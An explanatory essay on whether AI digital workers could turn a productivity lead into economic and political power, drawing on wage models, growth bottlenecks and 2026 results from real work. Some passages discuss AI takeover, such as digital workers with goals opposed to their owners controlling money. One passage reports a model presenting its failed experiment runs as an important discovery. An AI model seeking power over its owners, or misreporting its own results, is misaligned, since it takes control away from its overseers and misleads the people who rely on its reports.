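# Economic Domination by Digital Workers: How a Productivity Lead Could Become Political Power, and What Limits It

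## Digital workers, productivity gaps and economic power

A digital worker is an AI system that does work employers would otherwise pay people to do. Older writing often discussed the emulated human mind instead, a software copy of a particular person's brain that does that person's job. The economics is much the same for both. The productivity gap is the difference in output per unit of cost or time between digital workers, or those who run them, and everyone else. If that gap became large, whoever controlled the digital workers might gain far more income and wealth than others, and perhaps far more political power. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much of this would happen.

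Machines have taken over human work for centuries, and some of them shifted power between groups. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem for the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, gives two examples: urban merchants gained influence at the church's expense as printing spread, and capitalists gained power relative to landowners as factory machinery arrived. Each of these machines did a narrow kind of work, whereas AI could take over many kinds at once.

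Digital workers also differ from people in how they are trained, work and learn. A company that has trained one AI model can start another copy in about the time it takes to load a file, whereas a second surgeon takes as long to train as the first. The number of copies a company can run depends on its compute, meaning the chips and data centres they run on. Copies need no sleep, so each can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times the 40 hours of a full-time job. They may also work faster than people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with microprocessors running at two billion cycles a second, though this compares components and doesn't measure how fast a person or an AI completes a job. A developer who improves a model can update every copy at once, spreading any flaws along with the improvements,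 whereas an employer who finds a better method has to teach it to each employee.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AI copies the world can run grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. The 25-fold figure combines two trends from early 2025: the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the compute available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. The estimate covers how many digital workers there could be, but not how much useful work additional copies would find to do.

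As of December 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take humans around 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities that are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models' judgment lags behind their coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue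 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI is also widely used. OpenAI alone reported more than a billion active users in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

### Economic productivity as a route to power

Much of this debate starts with Bostrom's book. He imagined an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field and asked what it could do to get its way. He listed six abilities: intelligence amplification (improving its own design), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Economic productivity has the most obvious use, which *Superintelligence 8*, a summary from an online reading group on the book, describes as "making money to spend on taking over the world". Bostrom called an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.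 A firm whose AI accountants beat every human accountant would fall far short of that. He also thought a system could have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a very large number of human-like digital minds might have the economic superpower but be poor strategists.

These abilities could give an AI system what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) adopts his definition and distinguishes having such an advantage from using it. Under the paper's assumptions, the existence of an AI system able to dominate humanity is not yet a catastrophe.

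In Bostrom's account the lead comes mainly from self-improvement, and earning money plays a supporting part. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, took apart the formula behind it:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort going into raising it (Bostrom's "optimization power") and R is how hard it is to raise ("recalcitrance"). If the system works on itself, O grows along with I, and with R constant the result is exponential growth. Benthall then let R grow with I too, since a system would presumably find the easy improvements first. If both grow linearly,

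dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

and as I gets large the rate of growth settles at a/c. Intelligence then climbs in a straight line and nothing explodes. Benthall also looked at prediction, a skill on which most others depend. A program improving itself in isolation soon runs out of room there: it cannot calculate more accurately than perfectly, or faster than its hardware allows. After that it needs better hardware and better data.

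A workforce of digital workers could pay for the hardware and data that an isolated program lacks, so economic productivity may matter more than its modest place in Bostrom's list suggests. This is consistent with Benthall's argument that the difficulty of getting hardware and data depends on the environment, which here means chip makers, power companies and owners of data, all of whom charge for what they supply.

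More recently, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argued that AI systems that can step straight into human jobs could give their developer a large economic advantage over everyone else, even without an intelligence explosion or any further advance in capabilities. It added that this advantage could "potentially be converted into stable control", but that step is doubtful. In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to a broader version of it, from great intelligence to great power. He pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any spectacular gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but little effect on how mice live.

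### A workshop with hammers and hands

Producing more does not necessarily mean being paid more. Suppose a workshop has a few hammers and earns $10 on each stool it makes, after the cost of wood. Four people make 40 stools a day. A fifth, who sometimes has to wait for a free hammer, brings the total to 46.

Those six extra stools, worth $60, are the fifth worker's marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input. In a competitive market, the daily wage is also $60, because no owner will pay more than that for a fifth worker, and a worker offered much less can try another workshop. The owner would lose the same six stools if any of the five left, so all of them earn $60.

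The day's $460 then splits into $300 for the workers and $160 for the owner of the hammers. The labour share, the fraction of income paid for work, is 65%, and the capital share is the other 35%. Capital means everything productive other than human labour, such as hammers, chips, buildings and software.

Suppose the owner now doubles the number of hammers per worker. Whether capital's share rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which is a number for how easily capital replaces labour. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of capital. If σ is constant and markets are competitive, then

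capital income / labour income = A × (capital / labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where A is a constant. With σ at 2, doubling the hammers per worker multiplies the left-hand side by about 1.4, and capital's share goes from 35% to 43%. With σ at 0.5 the left-hand side halves and capital's share drops to 21%, because hammers are now plentiful, hands are scarce, and an extra hammer earns very little. At exactly 1 the split does not move.

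Economists call hammers and workers complements because a hammer needs someone to swing it, and more hammers generally make each worker more productive. A digital worker is more like a mechanical hand that swings a hammer exactly as a person does and rents for $20 a day. That makes it a perfect substitute for a human worker, with an infinite elasticity of substitution (σ), so no owner will keep paying a person $60 a day for work a machine does for $20.

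Bostrom drew the same conclusion for whole economies, and the economist Pascual Restrepo has since built a formal model of wages in such a world. According to the summary of Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, people would earn about what their substitutes cost, possibly less than they need to live on, and capital would earn all the income. In his view, this would happen if the substitutes were cheap and arrived quickly, regulation was light, and the law protected property strongly. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks instead that smart machines will always complement somebody. He expects the people who work well with them to become very rich and employ others as coaches, companions and, as he puts it, personal servants. Much therefore depends on whether some work remains for which machines are a poor substitute for people.

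The workshop also shows how workers can lose bargaining power, which is what a party can obtain because of what it could do or withhold if there were no deal. Before the mechanical hands arrive, a walkout by all five workers costs the owner the whole day's $460. Afterwards, the owner can rent five mechanical hands for $100 and keep $360, so the most the five workers can obtain together is $100.

Customers are also affected by who can get mechanical hands. If every workshop in town rents them, competition lowers the price of stools and buyers get much of the saving. If only one workshop can get them, its owner can still charge close to $10 and keep the saving.

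### From output to political power

The case for expecting economic domination strings several claims together, and any of them could hold while the next one fails.

1. Digital workers produce far more per dollar or per hour than people do, over a wide enough range of work to change total output.
2. The extra output moves income from wages to capital.
3. A small group owns that capital. If most households held shares in it, directly or through pension funds, a falling labour share would hurt them much less.
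4. One company, or one country's companies, can keep the gains from rivals and customers.
5. The winners turn their wealth, and other people's dependence on them, into control over political decisions.

No country or company is close to dominating the world economy today. Hadshar notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns even 1%. An exchange in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) began with the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano correctly replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. It would produce $10 trillion, about an eighth of a world economy of roughly $80 trillion at the time. Another commenter thought the requirement too strict, since a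 project might need to outmatch only a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or might steal resources instead of earning them. Christiano thought others were more likely to steal from the project, and he expected governments or others to seize many of an economically dominant firm's assets by force.

That exchange concerns a single jump in productivity. A smaller lead could eventually grow as large by compounding. This is the core of researcher Tom Davidson's argument that one country or company might outgrow everyone else.

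Digital workers could turn an economic lead into political power because large projects have so far needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Hadshar argues that whoever can staff such a project with AI no longer has to persuade all those people that it is a good idea, or at least a tolerable one. She also lists possible developments that would counter this concentration of power. An intelligence explosion might fizzle and let laggards catch up, and commercial competition might keep giving everyone access to better models.

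### Who would dominate

Three possible outcomes depend on different conditions: the owners of digital workers getting rich, their country dominating its rivals, and AI systems slipping out of human control. Evidence of the first is not evidence of the second, and neither shows that the third is happening.

The owners need legal protection. A company with a million digital workers holds them through contracts, share registers and courts, and its data centres stand on some government's territory. Christiano's seizure scenario and ordinary taxation both threaten owners more than anyone else. Bostrom's picture of people living comfortably on the income from their capital assumes that someone will keep enforcing their claim to it.

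A leading country already has courts and an army, but it also needs a large enough lead over other countries, and developing advanced AI first may not provide one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that very advanced AI could be decisive against a rival with today's systems but might not be against a rival only slightly behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Against a nuclear power, it would also have to undermine the threat of retaliation, which a higher national income does not do by itself.

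Bostrom had in mind the case in which digital workers themselves gain power, since the abilities on his list belong to the AI system and not to its owner. The workers would need goals that conflict with their owners' goals, and some control over money or compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats a takeover by AI and a takeover by the people who control it as separate dangers, though one can turn into the other. At present, whoever runs a digital worker receives what it earns. An owner who leaves the buying, hiring and lending to digital workers still has legal title to everything, but the workers move the money, and the title protects the owner only as long as the workers follow instructions.

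## How large the productivity gap is and what holds output back

Digital workers would first have to produce far more than people across a wide range of work to dominate an economy. In 2026 they were already dozens of times faster than people at some jobs, but no model's work was good enough to use at others. Much of the difference depends on how easily a computer can check the result.

### Results on real work

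In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code, had copies of Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. After that he ran as many as 64 copies at a time. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes. At first none of the new code worked, so the copies fixed one failure after another until it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. That took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use. The translation broke 19 things that Sumner knows of, and his team has since fixed them.

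Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which makes the AI version about 33 times faster. The saving in money was much smaller. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, three would have cost $750,000, about 4.5 times the AI bill, not counting Sumner's own time. He also writes that his team would never have done the rewrite by hand, so it was probably worth less than three salaries. Comparing the AI bill with the cost of engineers therefore overstates what the economy gained.

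Nobody ran the three-engineer version, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. People can also badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 programming tasks, some with AI and some without. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of the time AI has saved them.

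GitHub used coding agents to rewrite the software behind its Copilot coding agent in Rust. The agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks for roughly $120,000, according to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. That figure understates the full cost because it covers the AI but no salaries. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led the work while teammates built connecting parts and reviewed code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) adds that GitHub replaced the software in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout, which may help explain why the job took nine times as long as Bun's. Toub writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

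Both rewrites suited AI unusually well because the old program showed exactly what the new one had to do. Companies' everyday programming is messier. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tested models in September on private company code, with tasks such as getting bills right and calculating taxes. The best model succeeded 38.8% of the time, but the test had only ten tasks, so that number could easily change a good deal.

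The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own office work. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

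Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. The test was small and covered only one employer. Because the models worked alone, it also can't show how much faster Epoch's staff work with AI. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements might save its editor most of a day or no time at all, depending on how hard the remaining faults are to find.

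AI did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as product design and game development. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects (Rachyl Jones, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, 2025). By the middle of 2026 the figure was still under 5% (HCAMag, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*), though that figure predates the strongest current models.

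At the company level, OpenAI says its coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026). This figure measures the agents' working time but not what they achieved, so OpenAI's research could be going four times as fast as before or hardly any faster.

### Why a large gap gives a smaller gain

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 90 of them 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 54 minutes. The other 10 hours still take 10 hours, so the whole project takes 10.9 hours and goes about 9.2 times faster. In general,

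speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

where s is the share of the work that AI takes over and k is how many times faster it does that share. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With s at 0.9, no value of k gives a speed-up of more than 10, because the last 10 hours remain. An AI that worked 1,000 times faster than people instead of 100 times would save only another 49 minutes. It would help more to have the original AI take over half of the remaining 10 hours, which would raise the speed-up to about 17.

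Checking the AI's work can cancel much of the gain. If someone has to spend 10 hours on it, the project takes 20.9 hours and the speed-up drops from 9.2 to 4.8.

The formula fits a project with a fixed recipe. An economy is more flexible, because buyers can switch to whatever has become cheap and workers can move to whatever is still scarce. The elasticity of substitution, σ, can describe this too, if it now stands for how easily one kind of work replaces another. When σ is below 1 and workers can move freely,

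gain in output = 1 / ((1 − s) + s × k^(σ − 1))^(1/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of total costs that went on the automated work beforehand. With σ at 0 this is the first formula again. With σ at 0.5, automating 90% of the work with a 100-fold speed-up raises output about 28-fold, and the ceiling is 100 instead of 10. So the last tenth of the work always limits output, but how tightly depends on how well people can manage with less of it.

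### The bottlenecks

A bottleneck here is any step that stays slow while the rest speeds up. (Restrepo, in his model of wages, keeps the word for work that growth cannot do without.)

Some steps stay slow because AI still does them badly. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did well at clearly defined tasks such as coding and poorly at those that called for judgment. A new employee would probably not make Astra's mistake twice, but AI may well repeat it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a test in which models played a complicated board game over and over and showed little sign of learning from experience.

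Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the latest Claude model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

Checking becomes a bottleneck when AI produces more than people can read. No one at GitHub read all 800,000 lines of the new code, and the team relied on tests and selective review. Sumner had AI do much of the checking. Each reviewing copy of Claude saw only the new code and was told to assume it was wrong, and the reviewers caught serious bugs that would otherwise have got through. AI review works less well where no test can settle who is right. In Epoch's November round, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

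Digital workers need chips, buildings and electricity, all of which take time to produce. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons AI's growth might slow. Companies can also build faster in some places than in others. A campus in Inner Mongolia finished its first 120 megawatts within a year at about a fifth of the American cost, according to Linford's *China built an AI campus's first phase* (2026). In the United States, nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centres, according to Linford's *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (2026).

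The rest of the economy also has physical delays. A digital engineer might design a bridge in an afternoon, but someone still has to pour the concrete and wait for it to set. Robots could do the pouring, but the number available would depend on how fast factories could build them.

Businesses may also be slow to reorganise. When factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, they had to change their whole layout, because machines no longer needed to stand along one central shaft. The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues in an essay reposted by survival8 (2026) that such changes take decades. AI may spread faster, since a company can rent it over the internet and keep its building as it is. But the company still has to decide which jobs to hand over, who signs off the work and who is liable for mistakes.

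### What the weak-link models predict

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have built the best-known model of how such bottlenecks affect growth. In it, production is a chain of tasks and output depends heavily on the weakest links, which means σ between tasks is below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) first applied the model to American history. Within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. The gain from giving a task to a machine therefore keeps growing, and a 3-point difference doubles the machine's advantage after 25 years. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists.

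Their forecasts are much more modest than those of most AI developers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites forecasts that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Both come from a draft whose numbers may still change. Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the delay occurs because growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

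Computers are his favourite precedent. They have become far more powerful and are used nearly everywhere, yet the share of national income that pays for computing power fell from just under 4.5% in 2000 to about 3% today, according to Recall's summary of one of his talks. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew. If a digital workforce handled only some of the links in production, it could likewise become very productive while earning a shrinking share of income.

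The forecasts depend heavily on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. In the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, enough to double output in under six years. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects at least 30%, enough to double output in under three years, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. In the first formula, this means s rises faster. Raising s from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the ceiling on the speed-up from 10 to 100.

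### Aiming AI at the bottlenecks

People who expect fast growth reply to the weak-link models that whatever limits output becomes the most valuable thing to fix, so companies will apply AI to it until it no longer limits output.

A good deal of evidence suggests that they are right about work on a screen. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now hand part of that job to AI. The best average score on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to about 82% in under a month, if the two rounds are comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on a test of everyday computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

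The reply is weaker where the delay comes from other people or from physical processes. AI can draft a planning application in minutes, but it can't make a council approve it. A five-year test of a paint's durability still takes five years. The campus in Inner Mongolia suggests that much of the American cost of building data centres is avoidable, but Americans would have to agree to build differently.

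Computers are an imperfect precedent because they could not work on their own bottlenecks. People had to decide what to calculate, build the factories and run the offices that used them. Digital workers can already do some of that, so it is reasonable to expect their bottlenecks to ease faster than those of computers did, with permits, construction and long experiments among the last.

The best evidence of this would be a steady fall in the human hours behind each finished product, including hours spent checking and correcting. A company could test for it by giving AI agents to randomly chosen teams and counting what each team finishes. Chips and electricity would also become easier to get, and new data centres would take less time from application to opening. Growth in total output would eventually rise too, though official statistics would measure the rise imperfectly. Epoch AI calculated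 in August that they already understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year because they miss some of the value that chip designers such as Nvidia create, but an error that small could not hide a jump to around 13%.

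## What happens to wages when computers can do all the work

Digital workers could raise output enormously and wages hardly at all. How the gain divides depends first on how easily capital replaces labour, which the workshop example measured with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For a whole economy, a common formula is

Y = [0.5K^r + 0.5L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. In a competitive market, capital's share of income is then K^r / (K^r + L^r). With one unit of capital per worker, that share is 50% whatever σ is. Suppose the economy builds up 100 units per worker. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and capital's share falls to about 1%. If σ is 2, r is 0.5 and capital's share rises to about 91%.

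Wages rise in both cases. With σ at 0.5, output nearly doubles and the wage nearly quadruples. With σ at 2, output grows 30-fold and the wage 5.5-fold, so workers are better paid in the second case even though they keep 9% of income rather than 99%. A falling labour share therefore shows that capital owners' income is growing faster than workers', which can happen while wages rise. For domination, that gap matters more than whether workers are getting poorer.

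In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income if σ, the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI (how easily one can replace the other), is above 1. But it lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to other capital such as buildings. If α is a third, more AI raises wages as long as σ is below 3. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) starts from the fact that the average wage equals labour's share times output per worker. When the share falls, the average wage therefore rises only if output per worker grows faster than the share shrinks. In that paper's model, output per worker no longer grows fast enough beyond a certain point.

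Most evidence suggests that σ has been below 1 in the past. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found that publication bias had inflated their average of 0.9. Researchers and journals favour clearly positive results, which imprecise studies can produce only when their estimates are large, so these studies raise the published average. Correcting for this bias lowered the average to 0.5, and giving more weight to the better methods lowered it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, estimated the long-run American figure at between 0.45 and 0.87.

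The best-known dissenter is the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that σ had been above 1 for centuries, so wealth piling up among the rich kept widening inequality. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past but probably right about the future. If labour had not been holding production back, inventors would have had little reason to focus on saving labour, and each new technology could have permanently raised the growth rate. But growth in the leading economies stayed roughly steady.

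All these estimates are based on capital that needed people to use it, like the workshop's hammers. The past value of σ is therefore a poor guide to full automation, when machines can do every kind of paid work.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out where wages would end up under full automation. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that the world's compute keeps growing without limit, that markets are competitive, and that doubling both people and compute doubles output. Any kind of work can come from people, from compute, or from both:

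amount of work = people + compute / α

Here α is the compute it takes to match one person at that work. For work that no machine can do, α is infinite. Full automation means that every α is finite, though some may be so large that nobody would bother to use a machine. For physical work, Restrepo counts the robot's energy along with the compute.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, delivering goods and keeping order. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow forever with a fixed amount of it and a price that stays below some limit. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

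Suppose people make all the deliveries and compute does everything else. As compute grows, there are more goods to deliver but no more drivers. The price of a delivery rises until it exceeds the cost of using a machine, and firms then switch some deliveries to machines. The same happens with every other bottleneck, so people can keep a job entirely to themselves only if it is supplementary.

From then on, people and compute add to output separately instead of multiplying each other's effect. When only people could deliver, more computers made each driver more valuable, because there was more to deliver and no other way to deliver it. Now a driver who works a shift saves the α units of compute that would have made the same deliveries, and the economy can use those units elsewhere. Total output becomes

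Y = A × (machine compute + human compute)

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. Human compute is the amount it would take to replace everyone, with each person doing whatever job saves the most. (If people still have some supplementary work to themselves, they contribute somewhat less than this.)

A worker's marginal product, and therefore her wage, is A times the compute needed to replace her. If replacing a surgeon takes ten times as much compute as replacing a clerk, the surgeon earns ten times as much. The wage stays above zero because compute always has other uses, but it no longer rises when the world adds more compute. The same limit applies to supplementary work that only people do, because machines would take over that work if it paid more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them.

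Labour's share of income can then be no higher than

human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Suppose there is an economy of 100 people where one unit of compute can replace each person, and each unit produces $50,000 a year. With 900 units of machine compute, output is $50 million, wages total $5 million and labour's share is 10%. With 9,900 units, output is $500 million and labour's share is 1%, though each person still earns $50,000. As compute keeps growing, labour's share approaches zero.

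The real economy is far from that point. Restrepo puts the world's machine compute at about 10^21 operations a second and a person's at 10^15 to 10^18. Using the lowest figure for a person, eight billion people perform 8 × 10^24 operations a second, and machine compute would have to grow about 70,000-fold for labour's maximum share to fall to 10%. That would take around 12 years at the 2.5-fold annual growth of early 2025, or about 20 years using the highest figure for a person. These numbers are very rough, since nobody knows whether doing a person's job takes as much computing as a brain does. Better software would shorten the time by reducing the compute needed to replace someone.

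Technology can also raise wages in this model. If some of the compute does research, A rises, and every worker's pay rises with it. Output still grows faster than wages, by exactly the growth rate of compute. If compute grew by 20% a year, output might grow by 30% and wages by 10%. Workers' pay would then double about every seven years, while their share of income fell toward zero.

### Comparative advantage

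Economists usually answer fears about automation with comparative advantage: two parties gain when each specialises in the work they give up least by doing, even if one of them is better at everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics writer Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, applies this to AI. In its example, an hour-long appointment is worth $200 with a human doctor and $1,000 with an AI, but the same compute could earn $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it on patients would forgo $1,000, so the human doctor keeps her job.

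Medicine can be left to human doctors while AI is more valuable in engineering and compute is too scarce to do both jobs. As compute grows, the most valuable engineering gets done first, and eventually it pays to use some AI to treat the patients still waiting. A unit of compute then earns the same in medicine as in engineering. If a human doctor's appointments are worth a fifth as much as those the unit provides, she earns a fifth as much as it does. She may well gain by specialising in medicine, but if compute doubles again, total income from compute roughly doubles while hers stays the same.

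Restrepo compares human labour and computers to a small country trading with a very large one. The large country ends up making both of the goods they trade and setting their prices. The small country still gains from trade, but those gains don't stop its share of the two countries' income from falling. Human labour is like a small country with a fixed population, trading with one whose population keeps doubling.

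Smith thinks abundance strengthens his case because a richer society wants more from AI. There is then always a more valuable use for compute, and diverting it to ordinary jobs means giving up more and more value. In Restrepo's model, with technology fixed, the total value of the world's compute grows without limit, but wages depend on the value of one more unit, which falls and levels off at A.

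Comparative advantage protects a positive wage if compute is the only limit on AI, but it gives much less protection if people and machines need the same scarce resource. Smith gives the example of horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but needed urban land and human care that owners could use more profitably once they had cars. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for fun, but far fewer of them, and that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one. When Smith reposted his article in 2026, he added that it could be read as a case for laws that stop data centres from using up the land and energy people need.

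### How wages could rise for years and then collapse

Restrepo's formula describes where wages end up. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes how they get there. It treats all work as a set of very small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks, and people concentrate on the ones machines still can't do.

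Automation raises wages at first, because plentiful machines do the easy tasks well and people are scarce in the hard ones. But it also crowds people into fewer tasks. Eventually there is too little capital for machines to do every task they could, so some people return to automated tasks, where they earn the same as a machine. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. Before the fall, workers in that economy could have concluded from their rising pay that automation was good for wages.

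More capital pushes wages back up because it makes workers scarce again relative to capital. Wages therefore depend on whether saving and investment keep pace with automation, and on how hard human tasks get.

| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise with output, by roughly 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Run out in year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
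| Full automation in 5 years | Run out in year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink fast, but a hard remainder never runs out | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

If there is a limit to the complexity of what people do, as there must be if a brain is a finite computer, full automation arrives and wages collapse no matter how much people save. If there is no limit, wages depend on the pace of automation. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages rise forever as long as the set of human-only tasks shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they rise fastest when it shrinks by 9%. When it shrinks by 12%, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, so labour's share of output falls even though pay rises quickly. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes the same tension near full automation, between how fast people's tasks disappear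 and how much AI raises the value of human labour in the tasks that remain.

In this collapse, wages stay above zero but fall to what people would earn if no task had been automated, assuming no other technical progress. With starting values that Korinek and Suh chose to match a labour share of 66%, wages fall by almost two-thirds.

That figure helps settle a disagreement about whether workers gain from full automation. Restrepo shows that, in his model, workers as a group earn at least as much under full automation as they did before it. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before. In a competitive market they can't gain by moving, so they must already be earning at least that much. But Restrepo is comparing full automation with an economy that has no machine compute. In *Discussion*, a published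 comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that workers today start from partial automation and could lose by going the rest of the way. Korinek and Suh show that the loss could be large. In their model, wages can recover if automated research raises productivity, but that may take time, and people who have lost two-thirds of their pay would need something to live on in the meantime.

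The fall might be gradual or sudden. If compute limits automation, Restrepo finds that machines take over tasks one by one as automating them becomes worth the cost, workers gradually move to other tasks, and total wages keep rising. If software is the limit, a new program can replace a whole occupation at once. Workers whose last remaining task is automated this way lose the premium they earned because only they could do it.

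Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, and they think limited compute could delay automation for a long time. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But AI's running costs were falling tenfold a year in early 2025, so that delay looks too long for work done on a screen.

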